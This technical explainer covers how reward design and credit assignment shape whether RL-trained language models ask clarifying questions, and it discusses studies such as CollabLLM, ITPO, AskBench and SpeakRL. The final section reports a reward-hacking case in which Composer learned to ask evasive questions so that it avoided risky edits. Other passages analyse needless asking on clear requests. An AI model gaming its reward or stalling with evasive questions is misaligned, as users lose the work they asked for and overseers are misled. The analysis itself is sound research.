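To sample continuations, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play the user. They told it to start with vague demands, keep its messages short and make occasional mistakes. The window *w*, their term for the reward horizon, limits how many further turns the simulation covers. They set *w* to 2 and sampled three continuations for each candidate reply.

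The reward can rank replies for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, or score new replies during online training. Wu and colleagues did both, starting from the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The training tasks were writing documents, writing code and solving competition mathematics problems.

The token penalty differs greatly from the running example's penalty for an extra turn. For code and mathematics, λ was 0.0005, so 200 tokens incur a penalty of 0.1. A one-line question and a short reply might use 30 tokens, for a penalty of 0.015. The penalty therefore accounts for the time spent reading long answers but very little of the annoyance of an interruption.

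### A coding request under different rewards

One of Wu and colleagues' examples shows how the horizon changes the ranking. A user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a language-processing library. The user doesn't say which splitting method to use or whether to clean up the text first.

The untrained model immediately wrote a function that converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and common words such as "the", none of which the user had requested. The simulated user later corrected these assumptions, but the final code was still wrong. CollabLLM first asked about the splitting method and error handling, and whether the library was installed. Its final code passed every test, and the conversation used fewer tokens.

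| Reward | Ranking of the two first replies |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the reply, rated by a language model | Immediate code ahead |
| Task success of the reply | Both score zero |
| Task success, length and interactivity, with *w* = 0 | Question slightly ahead |
| MR with *w* = 1, 2 or 3 | Question well ahead, especially at 2 and 3 |

The helpfulness judge was instructed to look for actionable and sufficient information, so a question was unlikely to score well. Task success was tied because wrong code and no code both fail the tests. The question gets credit only when the window includes the code that follows it. The small lead at *w* = 0 came from the scores for efficiency and engagement, not from looking ahead.

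### Does looking further ahead improve training?

To see what a model learns from each reward, Wu and colleagues trained models with different rewards on document writing. Rewards that considered only the immediate reply did worse than MR that counted later turns. This was true even of the reward that combined task success with length and interactivity, which is MR with *w* = 0. Performance and efficiency generally improved as *w* grew from 1 to 3. Wu and colleagues chose *w* = 2 to balance those gains against the computation needed for simulation.

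This is the comparison in their paper that most directly isolates the horizon, and it covers only one task. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, ran a similar test on a broader set of requests. They took 4,930 detailed requests from users of a commercial assistant and removed information from each. Their method, DialogGRPO, maps out possible questions and simulated replies before training, then gives each question *e* the reward

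$$R(e) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_{\text{traj}}(\tau_k) + \alpha\,\min\big(|\Delta_e|,\, \delta_{\max}\big)$$

The sum averages the final results of *K* sampled continuations, τ<sub>k</sub>, each minus a penalty for its length. The other term rewards the number of missing details, |Δ<sub>e</sub>|, that the user reveals immediately, up to a cap. The table shows results for requests from which the researchers had removed both the aim and some details. Answer coverage is higher when the final answer meets more of the user's requirements and makes fewer unsupported assumptions.

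| Training reward | Answer coverage, from 0 to 1 | Missing details recovered per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Immediate term only | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Later results only | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Without the reward term for later results, the model recovered almost as many details per turn, but its final answers were worse. A horizon of zero can therefore produce a model that asks questions that seem productive but are about the wrong things. The researchers mostly compared questions with other questions at each point, so the result is better evidence about which question to ask than about whether to ask one. The simulated users were also cooperative, and Zhang, Bao and colleagues say their gains are probably an upper bound.

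### CollabLLM's results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues compared their models with the original Llama model and with the same model instructed to ask follow-up and clarifying questions. The table includes the two versions they trained with online reinforcement learning.

| Model | Documents, similarity to reference | Code, tests passed | Mathematics, correct | Interactivity for the three tasks |
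|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46, 22, 44 |
| Instructed to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62, 34, 46 |
| CollabLLM, PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78, 41, 52 |
| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92, 52, 60 |

The reported gains of online DPO over the instructed model are 18.5% better task performance, 13.3% fewer tokens and 46.3% more interactivity, each an average of relative improvements. In absolute terms, task scores rose by 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. The mathematics gain is eight problems out of 200, which could easily be due to chance.

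The gain in interactivity is much larger, but training was bound to increase interactivity because it was part of the reward. Under the judge's instructions, only an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" can get the top rating. Like the grade for well-made questions in *SpeakRL*, this part of the reward can favour a question that doesn't improve the result.

In the running example, suppose 95% of users mean matching rows. The direct answer is then worth 0.855 and asking is worth 0.71. If the judge rated the conversation with the question 0.15 higher for interactivity, asking would earn the higher reward even though the question is needless. Counting more later turns wouldn't correct this, because the interactivity bonus would still apply.

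### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants: the original model, the instructed one or CollabLLM. Each participant first made notes, then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant, and rated the document and the experience.

CollabLLM raised user satisfaction by 17.6%. People spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the instructed model, which often asked unnecessary questions. With CollabLLM, 56.9% of people rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% with the original model. Ratings of CollabLLM rose as conversations went on, while those of the original model fell. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", but another complained of having to repeat information.

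These results are encouraging because the participants were people rather than simulations. However, participants were told to answer the assistant's questions and couldn't leave before eight exchanges, so the study can't show how many ordinary users would put up with the questions. It also didn't include a model trained with *w* = 0, so the benefit could come from the other parts of the reward as well as from looking ahead.

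### More asking on clear requests too

Wu and colleagues tested whether the behaviour carried over to new tasks by giving the version trained on code questions about short stories from the Abg-CoQA dataset. The correct action is to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous and to answer when it is clear.

| Model | Correctly asks, ambiguous questions | Correctly answers, clear questions |
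|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.44% | 95.60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.26% | 90.40% |
| CollabLLM | 52.84% | 72.32% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification on far more of the ambiguous questions, but it also asked needlessly on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. Wu and colleagues point out that its average accuracy across the two groups is the highest of the three. That average weights both groups equally, which is reasonable only if about half of all requests are ambiguous.

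Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many requests are ambiguous. If both kinds of error are equally bad, CollabLLM does better than the original model only when more than a third of requests are ambiguous. In the running example, asking about a clear request loses 0.19 and failing to ask about the 60/40 request loses 0.17, so the threshold is 36%. If a wrong result also does damage worth 1, the threshold drops to about 14%. Herlihy and colleagues roughly estimate that 23% of requests are severely under-specified, which is between these two thresholds.

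A bonus for interactivity would produce this kind of excessive asking, but the experiment can't confirm the cause, because training on coding requests that nearly always left something out could have had the same effect.

### Predicting the user's reply before answering

CollabLLM uses simulated replies to score what the model wrote. Another approach trains the model itself to predict how the user will respond. Zeng, Das and colleagues call their version CToM in *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (October 2026). Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know and want.

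At each turn, the CToM assistant chooses to ask a question, draft an answer or submit the last draft it showed. Before showing a draft, it predicts the user's reply. If the predicted reply contains a complaint, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times. During training, a simulated user replies to every draft, including the discarded ones, and the assistant learns to predict those replies.

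The assistant also learns from the outcome of the conversation through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several rollouts of the same request. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 0.01\, C_{\text{effort}}$$

where *C*<sub>effort</sub> ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the number of turns with the length of the messages. It covers the whole conversation, which could last four turns for mathematics and six for code or writing. An extra turn by itself costs only about 0.001, compared with 0.1 in the running example.

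Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, using a larger Qwen model to simulate the user. The table gives task scores out of 100. The ordinary GRPO model was trained with the same reward but without instructions to plan, choose an action or revise.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| CToM without training to predict replies | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
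| CToM | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

Training the model to predict replies improved the score on every task. The user also had to write 8% fewer replies for code and 17% fewer for writing. The standard errors on code are about 3 points, so the differences between the trained models on that task could be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested the assistant with people.

Rewarding the whole conversation is not always enough to teach a model to ask. The ordinary GRPO model was trained with such a reward, yet on writing tasks it always stopped after one turn, as the untrained model had. Here too, the obstacle was probably that the model rarely asked questions before training. The CToM instructions got around this by making asking one of three explicit choices.

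Even then, the trained CToM assistant rarely asked questions on code (3% of its decisions) and never on mathematics, compared with 33% on writing. The mathematics problems were complete, so there was nothing to clarify. For code, the opening request already specified much of the function, and the assistant could also get information by showing a draft, because the simulated user could point out what was wrong with it. A draft would draw less information from a real user who can't tell that the code is wrong.

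The researchers also tried adding a bonus for varied choices, which kept the model asking. The share of questions rose to 22% on mathematics, 21% on code and 46% on writing, while scores fell by 7.1, 2.1 and 0.3 points respectively. Only the fall on mathematics is clearly larger than the sampling error, but it is a good reason not to treat the rate of asking as a goal in itself.

Two other methods extract more information from the user's reaction than a single score. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns a simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on each of the assistant's replies, alongside the reward for the task. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) uses no simulated user. A model reads the actual next message and writes a hint about how the previous reply could have been better. If a user complains that some customers still appear twice, the hint might be to ask what counts as a duplicate. However,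 this method uses only one later turn. After a clarifying question, the next message contains the user's answer but doesn't reveal whether that answer led to a better list.

### How far ahead to look

The reward has to count enough later turns to include the answer that the question is meant to improve. One later turn is enough if a single question settles the request, and each further question adds one. Counting mistakes that users notice only after receiving the result requires one more turn.

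For an agent that takes many steps alone, the horizon should cover the whole task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of supplying missing information to agents at different points in long tasks, over more than 6,000 runs. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the task, while information about the inputs remained useful until about halfway. A horizon of a few steps would therefore miss the benefit of the questions that agents need to ask early.

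Discounting each step is also risky for agents. Suppose the customer list takes 100 steps to produce, whether or not the agent asks first, and γ is 0.99 per step. The benefit of asking shrinks to about a third, but the penalty doesn't shrink because it comes immediately. Asking and guessing then score almost the same, at about 0.19 and 0.20, although asking is clearly better without the discount.

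The computation needed for simulation limits how many later turns the reward can count. With three continuations per reply, each turn of the window adds six generated messages, three from the user and three from the assistant. Wu and colleagues' coding data had 2,627 turns. Scoring two candidate replies at each turn would take about 63,000 messages with *w* = 2 and about 95,000 with *w* = 3, not counting the judge's ratings. Zhang, Bao and colleagues reduce the computation by simulating the conversations once before training and reusing them, but those conversations don't change as the model improves.

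Random variation is another limit. With three simulated users per response, the question about the customer list would score higher than the direct answer only about 62% of the time. Adding an unrelated later request to the horizon, worth 1 and answered correctly half the time whatever the model did before, would not change the average difference between asking and answering. But the developer would need more than twice as many samples to measure that difference as precisely.

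Later turns that do depend on the present reply can have the opposite effect. *MICA* (2026) varied the weight on full-conversation returns when training a model for emotional support. With no weight on them, the number of test cases the model passed varied more than three times as much as with a weight of 0.5. More weight also led to longer conversations, which may suit emotional support better than spreadsheet editing.

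Allowing more questions also stops helping eventually. *IntentRL* (2026) trained an assistant to question users before it researched a topic. Raising the limit from three rounds of questions to nine nearly doubled the share of the user's hidden aims that the assistant uncovered, from 14% to 27%. With twelve rounds, the share barely rose further and the reports got worse.

Simulator error may be the most serious limit, because a longer horizon relies on more simulated messages. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant on conversations of up to five turns, changing only the simulated user. They had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. The assistant trained with a language model playing the user, the usual method, won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant.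 The one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%.

CollabLLM also trained its assistant with a role-playing language model, yet people preferred the trained assistant to the original. The two studies used different assistants, rewards and tasks, so they don't contradict each other outright. But Suh and colleagues found one of the largest gaps between the two simulators in creative writing, which is similar to what CollabLLM's participants did.

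For most chat requests, a sensible starting point is the smallest horizon that covers the questions needed in 90–95% of under-specified requests, with no discounting (γ = 1) and an explicit penalty for each extra turn. In the shopping conversations, that would be two turns, the same as CollabLLM's window. Counting more turns adds expense and error, and can reward the model for influencing what the user wants. The developer can then rescore a sample of replies with one more turn. If the extra turn changes which reply scores highest with simulated users, but not when people continue the same conversations, the change probably comes from the simulator.

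## Giving credit to the turn that asked

With a long enough reward horizon, the better list counts towards the reward, but the reward is still one number for the whole conversation. Crediting each turn for its contribution means dividing that number between the question, which settled which rows to delete, and the later reply, which deleted them. The simplest algorithms don't divide it and give every turn the same credit.

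### Four conversations with one score each

Suppose the model samples four rollouts of the request to remove duplicates. In two it asks which duplicates the user means, and in two it guesses. Each approach produces one right list and one wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average return from the return *G*<sub>i</sub> of each rollout:

$$\hat{A}_i = G_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} G_j$$

Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which changes the scale but not the order. The average return here is 0.45.

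| Rollout | Return | Credit to every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, right list | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| Asked, wrong list | −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Guessed, right list | 1 | +0.55 |
| Guessed, wrong list | 0 | −0.45 |

The same good question receives a credit of +0.45 in one rollout and −0.55 in another only because of what happened afterwards, and a lucky guess receives the most credit.

These errors average out. Over many rollouts, asking returns 0.71 and guessing returns 0.54, so the question wins by 0.17. With *n* rollouts of each, the standard error of that difference is

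$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19 + 0.54 \times 0.46}{n}} \approx \frac{0.63}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The difference reaches two standard errors at about 56 rollouts of each. Training runs sample far fewer per request (*MICA* used four and *SpeakRL* eight), but the 56 can come from different requests because the model learns from many at once. Giving every turn the same credit therefore still works, but slowly, and most slowly for kinds of request that are rare in training.

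### What exact credit would look like

If we knew the expected return at every point, we could split each return exactly. Suppose the model asks half the time, so the expected return at the start is 0.625. Asking raises it to 0.71, a credit of +0.085. If the user replies, it rises to 0.80, but the model deserves no credit for the user's step. A correct list then brings the return to 0.9, a credit of +0.10 for the final reply, while a wrong list lowers it to −0.1, a credit of −0.90. Asking gets +0.085 whether or not the list is correct, and guessing gets −0.085 even when the guess is right.

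These figures compare each choice with the model's usual behaviour. The question's credit is +0.17 when compared with a direct answer, but −0.09 when compared with returning both versions of the list, which is worth 0.80 in the running example. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, makes this dependence explicit by defining an action's credit as the expected difference in return between taking it and taking another action in the same state, with everything afterwards following the same rules. A developer therefore has to choose the comparison before measuring credit.

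Zhang also distinguishes bad decisions from reasonable attempts to gather information that happen to end badly, and notes that most current methods judge both by the outcome. In the running example, 19% of sound questions do not lead to a correct list.

The methods in the survey include sampling more continuations, learning to predict returns, having a language model judge each turn, and measuring information gain. Most target mathematical reasoning or agents that use tools, so the few studies of conversations with users are more relevant here.

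### Averaging several continuations

The most direct way to estimate what a question is worth is to continue the conversation from it several times:

1. Save the transcript up to and including the question.
2. Sample several continuations, each with a user's reply and the model's next answer.
3. Average their returns.
4. Do the same for the other candidate replies, and subtract the average across candidates.

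To credit the final list separately, the developer repeats this from the transcript that includes the user's reply. CollabLLM's reward averages continuations in this way. REFUEL (Gao et al., 2024) is an earlier, related method. It returns to a turn, samples two replies and a continuation of each, and trains the model so that the change in the replies' relative probability matches the difference in later reward.

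The main drawback is the extra sampling, which Wang, Chen and colleagues put at a factor of eight to ten in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026).

If every continuation with a simulated user keeps the same hidden goal, averaging over the continuations removes the variation in the user's reply and the model's execution, but not the variation due to which user the model happened to get. For a guess about the customer list, this remaining variation accounts for 78% of the variance. Even with unlimited continuations per user, the developer would still need about 27 simulated users to establish that asking is better. The developer should therefore spend the budget on more users before adding continuations for each one.

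### Learning the value of each turn

A learned value function replaces the extra continuations with a prediction. A second network, often called a critic, reads the transcript *h*<sub>k</sub> at turn *k* and estimates the return from that point, *V*(*h*<sub>k</sub>). Training fits it to completed conversations. The credit for a turn is then its immediate reward plus the change in the prediction:

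$$\delta_k = r_k + V(h_{k+1}) - V(h_k)$$

With accurate predictions, the question about duplicates receives −0.1 + 0.9 − 0.625 = +0.175 when the user replies and −0.725 when the user leaves, for an average of +0.085. If the list then turns out to be wrong, only the list receives the −0.9.

In practice, PPO usually adds later values of δ to each turn's credit, with weights that shrink by a factor of λ per turn. At λ = 0, the question's credit depends entirely on the critic. At λ = 1 and without discounting, it again depends on the actual outcome, so the bad list counts against the question. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) uses a value function of this general kind to convert a preference between two whole conversations into credit for individual turns.

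A critic is least reliable where it has little training data. If the model seldom asks questions, few of the critic's training transcripts include a user's answer to one. Suppose the critic assigns such a transcript a value of 0.6 instead of 0.9. The credit for the question then drops from +0.175 to −0.125, so training discourages the model from asking, and the critic gets less of the data that would correct its estimate.

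The results for critics are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that PPO with a critic did better than RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, on document writing but worse on mathematics tutoring and medical consultations, even though RLOO gave every turn the same credit. They think the critic did worse there because accurate values are hard to learn when users behave unpredictably. For agents that use tools, Zhang describes a learned critic called AgentPRM, whose developers reported eight times better sample efficiency than with labels from repeated continuations.

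Some critics are also given the right answer or the rest of the conversation during training, as in SWEET-RL, another method in the survey. That makes predictions easier but doesn't remove the effect of luck. A critic that is told this user wants only matching rows removed will value the guess at 0.9 and the question at 0.71. It will score the guess higher for 60% of users, although the model had no information about which users those were.

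### Comparing rollouts turn by turn

*MICA* avoids a critic by comparing turns with one another. At each turn of an emotional-support conversation, a language model judges how much closer the user has come to feeling supported, and the improvement is the turn's immediate reward, *r*<sub>t</sub>. The return from that turn onwards is *R*<sub>t</sub>. The credit combines the two:

$$A_t = \alpha\,\frac{R_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

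Here μ<sub>t</sub> and σ<sub>t</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of returns at the same turn number across rollouts, while μ and σ are those of immediate rewards across all turns in the group. The researchers set α to 0.5.

They compared this with GRPO trained on the same judgements, summed into one score per conversation. The difference between the two therefore comes from how each assigns credit. The scores below are for emotional support, and higher is better.

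| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, one score per conversation | 28.2 | 73.6 |
| Immediate reward for each turn | 50.3 | 78.3 |
| *MICA* | 58.2 | 84.2 |

Splitting the same reward by turn helped considerably, and adding returns from later turns helped further. We should not expect the same gains for clarifying questions unless the immediate reward also changes.

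The opening question shows why, because its return from the first turn onwards is the return of the whole conversation. Comparing returns turn by turn therefore leaves its credit unchanged. If the only immediate rewards are −0.1 for the extra turn and 0 or 1 for a list, the other half of the formula has a horizon of zero. For the four rollouts above, the question that led to a right list would get +0.05, and the lucky guess would get +1.25. The formula suits clarifying questions only if the immediate rewards also include a score for the progress a question makes before any list exists.

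### Inferring each turn's share from outcomes

Wang and colleagues learn such a score without labelling any turns. Their method, implicit turn-wise policy optimisation (ITPO), trains a second copy of the language model, π<sub>φ</sub>, alongside the assistant. The score for turn *k* adds up, over the tokens *y*<sup>k,t</sup> of the reply, how much more probable the copy finds each token than a fixed reference model does:

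$$\mathcal{R}^k = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y^{k,t} \mid \text{earlier text})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{k,t} \mid \text{earlier text})}$$

Training adjusts π<sub>φ</sub> until the total score over all turns predicts the conversation's outcome. Wording that tends to appear in successful conversations scores higher. The method needs no extra continuations.

The formula scores a question using only the question and what came before it, so at any given point in training the question gets the same score whether the next list is right or wrong.

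The scores drift in scale during training, however, so Wang and colleagues also built a normalised version, Norm-ITPO. It turns the scores into shares *w*<sub>k</sub> that add up to 1, and gives each turn its share of the actual outcome *R*:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{R}}^k = w_k R, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{\mathcal{R}^k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{\mathcal{R}^j/\eta}}$$

The temperature η sets how evenly the reward is divided among the turns. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on three tasks in which the user leaves something unsaid at the start, with a larger Qwen model playing the user. The table gives results with RLOO.

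| How each turn gets credit | Mathematics, correct | Documents, similarity to reference | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same credit for every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Outcome split at random | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Outcome split by a language model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The random-split control shows that dividing the reward brings little benefit unless the shares carry information. The gain on mathematics could be chance, because it is small and the dataset has only 500 problems. The gain on documents is clearer, and Norm-ITPO also did better there with two other model sizes.

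Three experts also picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO's shares matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with about 16 expected from random picks. Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58. A strong language model therefore still judged individual turns more accurately, but it is slow to run throughout training.

Norm-ITPO has two weaknesses for clarifying questions, both of which follow from multiplying by the outcome. If the final list is wrong, *R* is 0 and the question earns nothing, however good it was. A question also has to share a successful outcome with the list that follows, while a direct answer keeps everything. When the algorithm compares only the rewards at the same turn, as RLOO does here, asking about the duplicates wins only if

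$$0.81\,w - 0.1 > 0.54 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > 0.79$$

A learned value function can avoid this by adding the rewards of later turns back in. Without one, a developer who lets the model choose between asking and answering should check whether questions receive a large enough share of the credit.

### Training on conversations that already exist

All these methods generate new conversations as the model changes. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, instead collect simulated conversations once, score each one, and fine-tune the model to imitate them in proportion to their rewards:

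$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \text{earlier text})\Big]$$

The method gives every action *a*<sub>t</sub> in a conversation the same weight *r*, so it doesn't separate credit for the question from credit for the answer. The suggested way to stop the model from asking forever is to multiply the reward by a discount factor for each question.

The method is simple to use because any program for supervised fine-tuning can run it. But each round of training changes the model only a little. Suppose half the stored conversations about the customer list contain the question, and each question multiplies the reward by 0.9. The average weight is then 0.73 for asking and 0.54 for guessing. A model that fitted this objective perfectly would ask 57% of the time, up from 50%. If only 1% of the stored conversations contained a question, it would ask about 1.3% of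 the time. For a larger change, the developer would have to repeat the training many times, collecting new conversations each time.

A variant subtracts the average reward for the request and divides by the standard deviation, which makes learning less noisy. It also gives failed conversations a negative weight, so it again discourages good questions that come before a bad answer. Mukherjee and colleagues report gains over supervised fine-tuning and DPO, but they didn't compare the method with PPO or GRPO.

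### Crediting what the user's reply revealed

Another approach scores the question by how much the reply raises the probability of a right answer:

$$c = P(\text{right} \mid \text{after the reply}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{before the question})$$

Zhang lists these methods under information gain. A developer can estimate the two probabilities by having the model attempt the task several times at each point and counting the successes. The question's credit then doesn't depend on whether the one list in the rollout happened to be right.

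For the customer list, a reply raises the probability from 0.54 to 0.9 on average, and the probability falls to zero if the user leaves. Averaged over all users, the credit minus the penalty for the extra turn equals the 0.17 advantage of asking over answering directly. The credit still varies from user to user. If the model always guesses matching rows, a reply from someone who wants matching rows adds nothing, while a reply from someone who wants one row per customer adds 0.9.

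Used carefully, this credit doesn't give the model a reason to ask needlessly. If each turn earns the rise in probability, and the final reply earns its actual result minus the probability just before it, the intermediate terms cancel over the conversation, leaving the actual result minus the starting probability. The model can't affect the starting probability, so the best policy stays the same, but useful turns get credit sooner. Researchers call this potential-based shaping, and *MICA*'s measure of progress follows the same idea. The cancellation works only if each turn's credit includes the rewards of later turns.

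The weak point is the probability estimate. Many implementations will probably use the probability that the model assigns to the text of a reference answer, which takes less compute than sampling attempts. That probability ranked questions less well than the outcome did in Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiment, and hints from a simulated user raise it too.

### Scoring the question itself

A developer can skip the estimation and have a judge reward good questions directly. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) do this with a set of test conversations called AskBench and a matching training method. They take a complete question with a known answer, have a language model remove or blur details, and store a list of what is missing. A judge model then plays the user, revealing only what the assistant asks for, and checks each of the assistant's replies against the list.

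| Turn | What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the final turn | Answers instead of asking | −2.0 |
| Before the final turn | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the final turn | Asks about some missing items | 0.8 |
| Before the final turn | Asks about all missing items | 1.0 |
| Final turn | Answers correctly | 1.0 |
| Final turn | Answers wrongly | −1.0 |
| Final turn | Is still asking | −2.0 |

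The customer list request is missing only one piece of information, so asking which duplicates the user means earns 1.0. A direct answer earns −2.0 even when it is right. If the model asks and then gives a wrong list, the rewards add up to zero, still two points more than any direct answer. This largely removes the credit problem, because a lucky guess can no longer make answering directly score higher than asking, and a handful of rollouts is enough to learn from.

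Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with these rewards on mathematical and medical questions. The table compares the trained model with the untrained one. The last two rows come from IN3, a separate set of tasks for agents, some vague and some clear.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to incomplete questions | 33.2% | 61.5% |
| Obtains every missing item before answering | 21.4% | 67.9% |
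| Keeps asking after obtaining everything | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Asks at least once on vague tasks | 64.7% | 94.1% |
| Answers clear tasks without asking | 100% | 62.5% |

The model clearly learned to ask about missing details. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement in correct answers comes from asking, because accuracy also rose from 65.3% to 93.6% on complete medical exam questions. Those questions needed no clarification, so training must have improved the answers in some other way too.

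A direct reward for asking also relies on the judge's scores for questions, which are less dependable than its scores for answers. When Zhao and colleagues had three models score the same 50 conversations, pairs of models agreed on whether the final answer was right in 96–98% of cases, but gave earlier turns exactly the same score in only 60–80%.

*SpeakRL* leaves the outcome out of the reward entirely. A judge gives 1 point for a good clarifying question and 0 for a poor one or none. The model can earn up to 1 more point for using the required format, which includes a place for a clarifying question. A reply that doesn't ask therefore can't earn full marks.

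In tests on simulated bookings of hotels, trains and restaurants, again with Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate rose from 25.6% to 46.2% and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. So rewarding the question alone can improve the final result when the tasks require questions.

But DPO did almost as well, at 45.7%, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. Its training pairs matched a successful conversation that included clarifying questions with a failed one that had the same goal but no questions. This comparison uses the outcome, without grading the questions separately. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer a judge of question quality over outcome labels. However, the pairs were easy to learn from, because the researchers designed every conversation without questions to fail.

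### Faster learning and clear requests

Suppose the developer keeps the running example's reward and adds a smaller, fixed bonus whenever the model asks. The gap between asking and guessing widens, so it takes fewer rollouts to detect. But the model gets the same bonus when nearly all users mean the same thing and it has little reason to ask.

| Bonus for asking | Rollouts of each needed | Asking wins unless this share of users holds the likelier reading |
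|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 79% or more |
| 0.05 | 34 | 84% or more |
| 0.10 | 23 | 90% or more |
| 0.19 | 13 | 100% |

A bonus of 0.10 for asking cuts the number of rollouts by more than half, but it also leads the model to ask needless questions when between 79% and 90% of users agree. Above 0.19, the model does best by asking about every request, even those with only one possible reading. Relative to the reward for the result, the rewards for asking in AskBench and *SpeakRL* are far above that level.

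Such a reward is safe only if something else in training teaches the model when to answer directly, and these training sets contain little that could teach this. Zhao and colleagues drew every training batch from incomplete questions. All 25,000 conversations used in *SpeakRL* contain an ambiguity that only the user can resolve, and *SpeakRL* acknowledges that its reward does not penalise unnecessary questions. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, the student or patient also withholds information at the start, although the reward depends on the result and includes no bonus for asking.

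The effect on clear requests is uncertain. The large fall on IN3, from 100% to 62.5%, could be chance. Every reported rate for clear tasks is a multiple of one eighth, so there may have been only eight of them, in which case the fall represents three needless questions. On complete medical exam questions, the same model answered 93.6% correctly, so it asked instead of answering in at most 6.4% of cases. It may have learned to recognise complete exam questions but not other kinds of clear request. *SpeakRL* has no comparable test, because its bookings nearly always require information from the user.

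Adding clear requests to the data isn't enough if the rewards stay the same. Under AskBench's rules, a direct answer before the final turn earns −2.0 even when no information is missing. An unnecessary question followed by a correct answer would earn −0.8 + 1.0 = 0.2, so the model would do better by asking. Clear requests need their own rule, under which a direct answer earns 1.0 if right and −1.0 if wrong, and a question earns −0.8.

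AskBench's method creates each incomplete question from a complete one, so the data for this already exist. A developer can train on both versions, so that the model has to work out what, if anything, is missing before it can tell which reward applies. The bonus is most useful early in training, when the model asks too rarely to learn from outcomes. Once questions appear regularly in the rollouts, the developer can reduce the bonus to zero and base the reward on the results of whole conversations.

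## Preventing needless and evasive questions

A model rewarded for asking questions can learn to ask when it should act. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, while the company was training its coding model Composer on the responses of live users.

### Composer's evasive questions

Cursor trains its model Composer on rewards derived from users' responses to the version in its product, and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes. At one point Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Cursor does want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but Jackson and colleagues write that under this reward "the incentive never reverses".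 Through monitoring, staff noticed that the editing rate had fallen, and they changed the reward.

A version of the customer list example shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward scores each reply separately, with 1 for a correct list, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a question. As before, 60% of users intend the more likely reading. Once the model knows what the user means, it succeeds 70% of the time on one messy list and only 40% of the time on another that is much messier.

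| Reply | Messy list | Very messy list |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | −0.16 | −0.52 |
| Return a list after the user has explained | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Ask any question, at any point | 0 | 0 |

With the first list, the model asks one question and then does the work. With the second, asking another question always scores higher than returning a list, however much the user has explained, so the model never returns a list.

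Counting the later result towards the question's reward prevents evasive questions only if the developer also decides how to score returning no list. Suppose the reward covers the whole conversation and each question lowers it by 0.1. Once the user has explained, returning the very messy list scores −0.20, while asking again and then returning nothing scores −0.10. If a wrong list does lasting damage, returning no list is better, and the model should say that it can't do the job reliably, which scores 0 and so beats the evasive question. If the user can simply undo a wrong list, as programmers can usually reject an edit, then returning nothing should score −1 as well. The evasive question then scores −1.10, so the model does better to try making the list.

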